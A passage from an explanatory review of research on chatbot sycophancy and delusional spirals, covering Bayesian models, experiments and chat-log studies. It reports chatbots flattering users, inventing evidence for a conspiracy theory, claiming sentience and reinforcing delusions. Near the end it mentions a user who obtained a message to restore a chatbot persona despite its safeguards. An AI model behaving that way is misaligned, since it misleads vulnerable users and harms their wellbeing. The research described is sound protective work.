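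A passenger who knew for certain that they were talking to a full-time factual sycophant could still learn from it. The chatbot can support the pattern 84% of the time if the pattern is real and 64% of the time if it isn't, so after a supporting report the passenger should multiply the odds that it is real by 84/64, or about 1.3. A contradiction is much stronger evidence, because the chatbot gives one only when it has no supporting fact to report. The passenger should then divide the odds by 36/16, or 2.25. The naive passenger uses 1.5 in both cases, which overweights agreement and underweights contradiction.

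### Whether ideal reasoners really spiral

The paper's title refers to spiraling "even in ideal Bayesians", and that phrase covers two very different users.

The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts out completely certain that the chatbot is impartial. The rule cannot shift a belief held with complete certainty, so this user learns nothing about the chatbot from even a hundred flattering replies in a row. "Ideal" is therefore too strong a word for this user, and the 50% figure comes from the user's wrong assumption. The result is still useful because it shows that one wrong assumption about the source is enough to cause spiraling, even if the user isn't lazy, vain or bad at reasoning.

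The informed user has the right model of the chatbot, and this puts a strict limit on how often they can go wrong. The limit doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows from the setup, and the impartial chatbot shows why. Take a large group of passengers who all start at odds of 1 on the pattern, when there is no pattern. After one report, 40% of them have odds of 1.5 and 60% have odds of 2/3. The average is

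0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1

so the average odds haven't moved. The same balance holds in every later round, whatever the odds are by then. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Suppose each passenger leaves the conversation on reaching 99% confidence in the false hypothesis, which is odds of 99. The group's average odds must stay at 1, and nobody's odds can be negative. If more than 1 in 99 passengers reached 99% confidence, their odds alone would bring the average above 1. So at most 1 passenger in 99, or about 1%, can ever become that sure of it, however long the conversation lasts.

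The balance depends on the user's assumed probabilities matching the chatbot's real behaviour. Naive users lose this protection as soon as the chatbot flatters them, and at π = 1 their rate is about fifty times the limit. Informed users keep it, but because they don't know π, the limit applies to their average rate over all the values they consider possible. In the simulations, these are all values from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The rate can exceed 1% at some values if it is lower at others, so the chart's peak of 1.5% is consistent with the limit.

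An informed user's spiral is therefore the kind of bad luck that even a perfectly calibrated person sometimes has. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to "Bayesian persuasion" in economics, where a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to seek can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is apt, and the prosecutor's influence is limited in the same way, because the judge convicts more often but is still right as often as the judge expects to be.

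The claim that sycophancy harms informed users still stands. They spiraled significantly more often at moderate levels of flattery than with an impartial chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues point out that a small increase matters when chatbots have a billion users. But the result gives little support to the idea that awareness offers weak protection, since it works very well within the model. Its main drawback is that the user learns less.

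Chandra and colleagues also describe their ideal reasoners as an upper bound on how robust real people can be, but this is doubtful. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot says will never spiral in this way, and so does better on this measure than either simulated user. Someone who ends the conversation after a few compliments may also do well. Ideal reasoners are best at extracting as much truth as possible from a source they can't fully trust, which a person doesn't need to do just to avoid being fooled.

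### A group average that stays put

Batista and Griffiths describe a gentler form of sycophancy. Their user also states a hypothesis drawn from their current belief, but the chatbot responds with an example of the sort that would turn up if that hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most flattering report. With the numbers from the train example, a passenger who says the pattern is real gets a day that fits it 3/5 of the time, and a passenger who says it is a coincidence gets one 2/5 of the time. The passenger assumes that the examples come from the real railway.

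For a passenger who is 60% sure of the pattern, the chance that the next example fits is 0.6 × 3/5 + 0.4 × 2/5, or 52%. A fitting example raises their belief to 69.2%, and one that doesn't fit lowers it to 50%. Their average belief afterward is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%, which equals the original 60%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens. Write P(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and P(d) for the chance that the user gives to seeing an example d. Bayes' rule sets the new belief at P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ P(d), where P(d | h) is the chance of the example if h is true. To get the average new belief, multiply each possible result by how often the example really occurs, and add them up:

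average new belief in h = Σ P(d) × [P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)] = P(h)

The first P(d) is how often the chatbot actually gives example d, and the second is how often the user expects to see it. They are equal because the chatbot picks a hypothesis in proportion to the user's belief in it and then picks an example that fits, which is also how the user's expectations are formed. The two terms therefore cancel, and the remaining probabilities P(d | h) add up to 1, so on average the examples leave the user's belief unchanged. An honest chatbot would instead draw examples from the world, and the user's average belief would move towards the truth.

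But each passenger's confidence drifts away from 60%. A passenger who reaches 90% mostly says there is a pattern and gets examples that support it, while one who falls to 10% mostly says it's coincidence and gets examples that support that. Eventually nearly everyone becomes almost certain one way or the other. Of 100 passengers who start at 60%, about 60 will end up sure of the pattern and about 40 sure of coincidence.

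A researcher who surveyed such a group before and after, and compared only the average belief, would conclude that the chatbot had no effect, because the harm shows only in how sure each person has become. Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on people, using a game in which players try to work out a hidden rule about numbers.

### Beliefs that start out improbable

A starting belief of 50% is reasonable for a question on which the user has no view, but too high for an outlandish claim. Before May 2025, Brooks would presumably have thought it very unlikely that he was about to break the world's encryption.

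Chandra and colleagues say that their results don't depend strongly on the settings. They write that a higher initial belief in the truth reduces spiraling overall but leaves the relative patterns between conditions unchanged. They may be right about the patterns, but the overall reduction can be very large. The table gives the calculated shares of naive users who end up certain of the false hypothesis when every reply is sycophantic and the chatbot can invent its reports.

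| Starting belief in the falsehood | Chatbot of Chandra and colleagues | Chatbot of Batista and Griffiths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 26% | 40% |
| 31% | 10% | 31% |
| 23% | 2.6% | 23% |
| 12% | 0.06% | 12% |

When the starting belief is 1%, the share in the middle column is less than one in a billion, because the passenger almost always says that the delays must be a coincidence and the chatbot's flattering agreement strengthens that sensible view. In the right-hand column, the share is about 1%, which would still be 10,000 of every million people who start with a faint suspicion.

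The more flattering chatbot produces fewer outlandish beliefs because it supports the user's first opinion so consistently that a remote possibility never comes to seem more likely. The less flattering one sometimes gives a user who doubts an outlandish idea an example that supports it. The two models' results differ so widely that neither can reliably be used to estimate how many real users will spiral.

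Both leave out how an outlandish idea becomes a serious possibility. Part of the problem is probably the assumption that people voice opinions in proportion to how much they believe them. Someone who gives a theory a 1% chance may still spend the whole evening asking about it because it would be exciting if true. If the passenger brought up the pattern in every message and the chatbot always supported it, the obstacle in the table would disappear, and 23 replies would raise a naive user's belief from 1% to over 99%.

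The cases suggest other routes to false belief that the model leaves out. A chatbot can introduce the idea itself, as ChatGPT did when it introduced Torres to the "Breakers", but the model's chatbot never proposes a hypothesis. Beliefs can also grow in stages. Brooks moved from a remark about physics to a new kind of mathematics, then to broken encryption, and each step may have seemed fairly likely to someone who had accepted the one before. The model can't represent this because it has a single hypothesis, fixed from the start.

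Brooks's 50-odd requests for a reality check are even harder to reconcile with the model. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's doubts when he voices them, and 50 such replies would have ended the spiral. But ChatGPT reassured him each time, so it appears to have been agreeing more with the story they had built together than with his latest message.

### A chatbot that stays consistent with itself

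*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that allows for this, fitted to about 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not.

In their model, every delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect then fades. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. The researchers estimated how strong the effect is along each of these four paths and how quickly it fades.

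A version of the model without the path from chatbot to user fitted the logs significantly worse, which counts against the view that chatbots merely echo what users would have written anyway. The user's effect on the chatbot was the strongest at first, but it halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the most important overall, with its earlier delusional messages on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would also be delusional. The other three paths raised the odds by between a quarter and a half.

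Mehta and colleagues call the chatbot a "flywheel" that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a false belief, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. A less sycophantic chatbot that still sticks to its own earlier replies just as much might start fewer spirals but still be bad at ending them.

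The researchers acknowledge limits to this evidence. They only observed conversations, so a hidden cause could produce the same statistics. For example, a long discussion of one theory will contain many similar replies in a row because the subject hasn't changed. The participants were also a small group who had been through severe episodes and had offered their logs to a study of harm. But the test in which the researchers controlled how much of the earlier conversation GPT-5.4 received supports the same conclusion, since the chatbot encouraged delusions more when it received more of that history.

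The labels also describe messages rather than beliefs. A user who writes "so the formula works" may be 60% sure or 99% sure, and Mehta and colleagues' data include no measure of confidence. Chandra and colleagues model confidence but have no data, and nobody has yet combined the two approaches.

### Tipping points

A group of physicists and engineers in India have turned the problem into one about stability. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's belief by a number L, the natural logarithm of the odds on the delusional view. L is 0 for an undecided user, positive for one who leans towards the delusion and negative for one who leans towards reality. In the simplest version, it changes over time as follows:

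rate of change of L = a × L − 2r × sinh(L)

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot, which pushes the user further in the direction they already lean. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision, and r sets its strength. The function sinh(L) is close to L when L is small but grows exponentially when L is large, so the second term exceeds the first once L is large enough.

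If a is less than 2r, the pull toward indecision is stronger whatever the user currently believes, so the user always drifts back to being undecided. Once a exceeds 2r, indecision becomes unstable, and the user settles into one of two stable states, one delusional and one realistic. Ghosh and colleagues therefore expect a sharp threshold, where a slightly more flattering chatbot or a slightly vainer user could make the difference between no lasting effect and a stable delusion.

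The valleys can fall short of extreme confidence. Solving the equation shows that when feedback is twice the critical strength, the user settles at about 90% confidence. Feedback has to be nearly 11 times the critical strength to hold the user at 99%. By the standard of Chandra and colleagues, most newly trapped users would be in a spiral that never became catastrophic.

The model by Ghosh and colleagues represents outside evidence as a steady push towards reality. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, values the paper uses in one of its illustrations, a push weaker than about 0.9 lowers the user's confidence a little but leaves them in the delusional valley. A stronger push removes the valley, and the belief moves to the realistic side and stays there even if the evidence stops. Small objections therefore wear off in this model and only a large one changes the person's mind for good, whereas under Bayes'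 rule small objections add up.

That would match a user who dismisses weeks of mild objections and then gives up the belief after a single blunt one. But the equation is an assumption about how people behave. The paper doesn't fit it to any person or chat log, and nobody has measured a user's "flattery gain". The paper's most usable suggestion, which hardly depends on the mathematics, is to open several separate conversations, lean slightly one way in some and the other way in others, and see whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence.

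In all of these models, the chatbot's tendency to flatter is fixed in advance. In a model by Gallacher, as summarized in *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), the chatbot's sycophancy instead changes in response to the user's satisfaction. A user who rewards agreement gets more of it, spirals develop faster, and the chatbot can become a flatterer without anyone having designed it to be one. This resembles the effect of training on human feedback, except that it happens with a single user rather than across many.

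### Other people

The simulated users talk only to a chatbot, but real users also have other people in their lives, such as Brooks's friends and Torres's mother. *Teacher Knows It Best* places the simulated users in a social network, where each person's belief also moves towards those of the people they know. Some well-connected members, called teachers, ignore social pressure and move towards the truth at a steady speed. In the simulations, a few teachers can eventually pull the whole network out of a shared delusion.

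Ghosh and colleagues also ask how to allocate a limited budget, which they define as the teachers' share of the network's connections multiplied by how fast they learn. If the teachers start out sufficiently deluded themselves, a few who learn quickly do better than many who learn slowly. However, the rescue follows partly from the model's assumption that the teachers' confidence in the truth and their influence on everyone else both grow without limit. In real life, a deluded person may stop speaking to relatives who become ever more insistent.

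A chatbot's influence can also spread from the user to other people. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reproduces the model by Chandra and colleagues and adds a friend who talks to the user afterwards. The friend correctly assumes the user is honest, but what the user reports depends on what the chatbot has led them to believe. At a high level of sycophancy, about 45% of naive users became deluded and almost no informed ones did. Yet informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion to their friends as naive users did. Limiting the chatbot to true facts cut the distortion by roughly 85%.

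Konigsberg suggests that the surprising result for informed users arises because their views sound moderate, so friends don't question them. His measure of distortion suggests a less alarming explanation. It compares the friend's final belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who has discounted a flattering chatbot is still near 50% and has nothing useful to pass on, whereas an impartial chatbot would have taught the user something true. The friend's lost chance to learn therefore counts as distortion, even if the friend is only left undecided about whether the trains follow the prime numbers and is not becoming delusional.

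## Experiments on how agreeable chatbots change people's confidence

Researchers test how real people respond to flattery by randomly assigning them to chatbots that agree, disagree or stay neutral. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, so a clear difference in confidence afterwards is good evidence that the chatbots caused it.

### A guessing game about numbers

Batista and Griffiths adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then test the guess on sequences that fit it, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was simply that the numbers increase, so these tests always succeeded and seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow.

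In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The 557 participants played three rounds. In each round, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the later sequences depended on the chatbot's instructions.

| Chatbot | Instructions | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
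|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Run the game, with no guidance on which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Rule-confirming | Show sequences that fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Agreeable | Validate the player enthusiastically | 11.8% | Given only in a chart |
| Rule-disconfirming | Show sequences that break the guess but obey the real rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | Show even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

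If a player guessed "goes up by two", the rule-confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while the rule-disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. The default chatbot produced much the same results as the rule-confirming one, although nobody had told it to favour the player's guess. Its examples followed the real rule, so it misled players only through its choice of examples, as the factual sycophant did in the simulations.

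The difference between the default group's change in confidence (+5.4) and the random group's (−56.8) comes mostly from the effect of the random sequences. Confidence ratings can't fall below zero, so the random group must have averaged at least 56.8 at the start. The default group had seen the same first sequence, so it presumably started at about the same level and finished above 60, although only about 6% of its players were right. Most of that overconfidence existed before the chatbot chose any sequences. The default chatbot added a little more, but its main effect was to leave uncorrected a mistake that random sequences would often have exposed.

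The game measures overprecision, or excessive certainty, which is one of the three forms of overconfidence. It measures this unusually well because the correct rule is known. Some of the differences in the table are uncertain. For example, the gap in discovery between the rule-confirming and rule-disconfirming chatbots could easily be due to chance.

Dropout was also uneven, with about 16% of the random group never giving a final rating, compared with under 2% of the rule-confirming group. This can't explain the main result, because the random group's confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average even if every missing player's confidence had stayed the same.

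The larger limitation is that the game was short and mattered little to participants. The median participant took 5.4 minutes, and the chatbot chose only two sequences before the final rating. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that people may respond differently when discussing beliefs they care about.

### Political opinions and personal quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss politics with chatbots in three experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, challenged another group's views and had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning cats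 and dogs.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while a chatbot that challenged people made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

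A second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the design to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The last, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of flattery and information by having some chatbots give facts and others only agree or disagree. The agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that chooses facts to suit the user may therefore harden opinions more than one that only flatters.

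Greater certainty about gun control is not clearly overprecision, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. The experiments measured overplacement more directly. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves higher, relative to the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A brief chat can't have made one randomly chosen group more intelligent than another, so the increase wasn't justified.

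Effects were larger in experiments on personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in total and published them in *Science* in March as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint with the same title had reported two of the experiments.

In one of these experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where members judge who behaved badly. The researchers picked disputes in which members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour, then rated how far "in the right" they felt on a seven-point scale. Those who read the endorsement scored about 2 points (62%) higher than those who read the criticism, and were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends.

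Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. The sycophantic chatbot raised the rating by about 1 point, or 25%, and reduced willingness to make amends by 10%. The effects were smaller than with the imagined disputes, perhaps because people know more about their own conflicts and have already made up their minds.

These ratings come closest to overestimation, in this case of one's own conduct. For the Reddit disputes, the forum's verdict is a rough standard for judging that participants were wrong. The real conflicts had no independent verdict, so the result shows that participants were more convinced they were right, but not whether they were mistaken.

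Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, but did not include a neutral one. Part of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves. The researchers had looked at neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

### Agreeable chatbots compared with ordinary ones

Flattery appears to matter less when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with an ordinary chatbot or with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one.

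The ordinary chatbot favored the user's initial leaning, giving on average 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up closer together than those who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, but choices were still no more extreme than without a chatbot.

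In tasks with a correct answer, people's accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary chatbot, and their confidence in their decisions rose by 0.14. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the biased advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the bias. Greater confidence may be justified when accuracy also rises, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot caused overestimation.

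This result may not carry over to the kinds of beliefs involved in spirals. A chatbot can tell someone choosing an investment many relevant things they hadn't considered. It has much less independent information about a private theory the user invented last week, and most of what it says may elaborate on the user's own messages.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, reported another null result. They had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, social media moderation and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. People's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

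With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the overall rise in confidence may have come just from thinking about a topic for a few minutes. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary chatbot. Like the political experiments of Rathje and colleagues, this study measured people's certainty in their opinions on questions with no agreed answer.

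The differences may be small because ordinary chatbots are already so agreeable that extra flattery adds little. In separate tests by Naveed and Fain, the version with no special instructions agreed with a user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral. The default chatbot in the number game also behaved much like one told to confirm guesses. But this doesn't explain why ordinary chatbots reduced extremity or had no clear effect on it when compared with no chatbot or with a chat about pets. How much an ordinary chatbot increases confidence seems to depend heavily on the task.

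### Weeks of flattery

Most of these experiments took place in a single sitting. The main exception is a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. They used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns about personal matters, often involving a questionable plan, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

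Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those with the neutral one, although they were more certain than those whose chatbot challenged them. The trial also compared the sycophantic and neutral groups for overplacement, which means rating oneself more highly than the average person, and found none.

The result on self-ratings seems to conflict with what Rathje and colleagues found. The boost they reported may wear off, or may depend on discussing politics or on the choice of comparison group. No experiment has yet tested these explanations against each other.

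In the trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This could contribute to delusional spirals if it made them less likely to consult other people about a strange idea, but the trial did not test that.

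The trial's design made a spiral unlikely. The researchers wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation, and participants chose their topics from a list of 16, so no single idea could grow from one session to the next the way Brooks's theory did. The trial is good evidence that weeks of flattery about various everyday problems don't make the average person steadily more certain, but much weaker evidence about weeks of flattery on one theory.

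Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had people chat with the companion app Replika or play word games over several weeks. Its surveys measured loneliness, self-esteem and how human the chatbot seemed, among other things, but not delusion-like beliefs.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

The nearest thing to an experiment on outlandish beliefs involves deliberate persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it, as the researchers had instructed.

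Participants who talked to a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed started with an average belief in their theory of 55 on a 100-point scale. Their belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied with the instructions just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so for most participants greater belief meant greater overprecision.

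One participant started the conversation 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied invented evidence, and the participant began to write about standing up to people in power. By the end, their confidence was 99%, which meets the threshold Chandra and colleagues set for a catastrophic delusional spiral.

GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. A belief that one conversation can undo isn't fixed in the psychiatric sense. This participant was also far from typical. When the version without safeguards argued for a theory, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards it. Most of the others became slightly more willing to think it might have some merit.

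The chatbot in these experiments argued for the theory because the researchers had told it to, and would have done so however the participant responded, so it was not sycophantic in the usual sense. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can make an ordinary person nearly certain of something outlandish in one sitting, but they don't show that agreement alone can do this. The chatbot's arguments increased belief in a theory but did little to change what participants would say publicly, judging by the mock social media posts they wrote.

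When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12. The share of its checked claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In the simulations, too, limiting a chatbot to facts made spirals rarer among trusting users but did not eliminate them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

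### Why nobody has tested a full spiral

No experiment has followed anyone through the later stages of a spiral, in which people dismiss objections, withdraw from others or upend their lives. The reported cases also develop over far longer periods than the experiments cover. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a survey that collected 185 reports of harm, found a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the 64 reports that gave a duration. About 40% of the reports described a loss of insight, and more than half described social isolation.

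The experiments cover parts of the early stages of delusional spiraling. They show that chatbots can leave people far too sure of a wrong guess, make them more certain that they were right in an argument, and persuade some of them of a conspiracy theory. No experiment has tested whether a person's growing confidence draws stronger agreement from a chatbot, which then raises the person's confidence again, in a loop that turns a passing idea into a conviction.

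To test delusional spiraling fully, researchers would have to give people a chatbot they expected to make some of them delusional and let the conversations continue. If a participant stopped sleeping or planned to leave their job, the researchers would have to step in, and the experiment would end just as the later stages of the spiral began.

Existing studies take precautions that rule out such an outcome. Naveed and Fain limited their chatbots to harmless topics so that the sycophantic versions would not sway people on anything important. Cheng and colleagues asked participants for fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing them. Costello and colleagues corrected the chatbot's false claims straight afterwards, which was necessary to protect participants but means we don't know how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

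Even without these limits, severe spirals could be too rare for experiments of this size to detect. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group. Suppose that three weeks of flattery caused a severe spiral in one person in 1,000, a rate invented for illustration. There would be about a 70% chance that nobody in the sycophantic group had one, even though the same rate would mean about 1,000 spirals among a million users. A few extreme cases may also barely change an average, so a null result for the typical participant doesn't rule out serious harm to a small minority.

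A more acceptable trial might test whether less flattery protects people, instead of whether more flattery harms them. Researchers could recruit people who already spend hours a day discussing a single theory with a chatbot, give half of them a less flattering version, and see whether that half becomes less certain of the theory than the rest. The trial would need careful monitoring, and it would show only whether reducing flattery helps people who have already started to spiral.

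### Whether people notice flattery

People can recognise sycophancy when they read someone else's conversation. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire with 877 people who read chats between a user and a chatbot. Readers gave clearly higher sycophancy scores to chatbots instructed to flatter. The ratings distinguished three qualities: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers thought less of obsequious chatbots but liked excited ones.

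Users seem to find it harder than outside readers to notice a chatbot's bias. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described a chatbot that merely echoed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". No study has asked users and outside readers the same questions about the same chats, so the size of the difference is unknown. But a chatbot that shares a user's opinion naturally seems fair to that user, and outside readers don't have this reason to overlook its bias.

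Users can recognize heavy flattery, as the simulated informed users did. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people found a chatbot insincere and lost trust in it when it was both agreeable and very friendly. Participants in the decision experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

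But moderate flattery remains popular. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, although it had been instructed to stay respectful.

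### Whether noticing protects them

Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to make people less susceptible to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people AI-written replies to an imagined dispute, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but sycophantic replies increased their sense of being right just as much.

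That doesn't settle the matter, because people can know they are talking to an AI without suspecting it of flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested explicit warnings in an experiment where 2,800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. A banner above the chat warned one group about sycophancy and a second group about both sycophancy and the social harm it can do. A third group saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and a fourth saw no banner. The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

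This is the best evidence so far that awareness alone gives real users little protection. In the mathematical model, by contrast, informed users rarely spiraled, because the simulated user discounts every reply by exactly the right amount. A real person may believe a warning and still think that a specific reply about their own quarrel is correct. This fits the cases of Torres and Brooks, who both suspected flattery and carried on.

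Other kinds of warning can work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in Britain in which GPT-5.6 Terra argued for an assigned position on a political issue for two to six turns. Some participants were told only that they were talking to an AI, while others were told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing this intention made the chatbot less persuasive.

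The difference may arise because people warned that a chatbot is trying to change their mind can defend the opinion they already have, while people warned that it is flattering them have to question that opinion, usually with no counterargument to hand. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also differed in their topics and chatbots.

Specific corrections have worked better than general warnings about sycophancy. When Costello and colleagues told people that the chatbot had misled them and had it rebut its false claims one by one, belief in the conspiracy theories fell below its starting level, by almost 6 points in the experiment without safeguards. These participants learned which statements were false and why, whereas users who see a banner about sycophancy have to work that out themselves.

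## Chat logs of affected users, and tests of newer models

Because it would be unethical to put people through a full delusional spiral, researchers can instead study the records of people who have already been through one. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067.

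Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions. About half of the remaining logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half involved AI sentience.

The logs vary greatly in size. One participant's log makes up 31% of all the messages, and the three largest together make up 57%, while the smallest has 125 messages. Any percentage calculated across all messages therefore mostly describes a few people.

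### How a language model labelled the messages

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 possible message codes, or labels for messages, which they later cut to 28. Examples are "chatbot claims to be sentient" and "user expresses suicidal thoughts". The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, the user's mental health, and harm to oneself or others.

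There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the 28 codes. For each code, they gave Gemini a message, the three messages before it, and a definition with examples. Gemini then rated from 0 to 10 how well the message fit the code. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match, but the cutoff was 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

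To check the results, the researchers compared Gemini's labels with human judgments in 560 cases. Gemini had applied the code in half of them, and the other half were chosen at random. Three people judged each case without seeing Gemini's answer, and Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa with the human majority was 0.57. The human judges' kappa with each other was slightly higher, at 0.61, so much of the disagreement probably comes from codes that are hard to apply.

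Gemini's mistakes were mostly false alarms. In the 280 random cases, it applied the code 49 times, while the human majority applied it 25 times. The study's percentages may therefore be considerably too high, though the error varies by code. For the code about chatbots overstating their abilities, Gemini's labels matched people's barely more often than by chance.

Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The confirmed counts should contain few false alarms, but they leave out any messages that Gemini missed.

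### What the messages contained

Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. Such claims appeared in all but one of the logs, and every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Moore and colleagues also report that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, but that figure covers a much wider category, including messages in which a user treats the chatbot as a person or either side talks about awakening and consciousness.

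Some users developed rituals to preserve "their" chatbot. One asked for a message that would bring back the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations.
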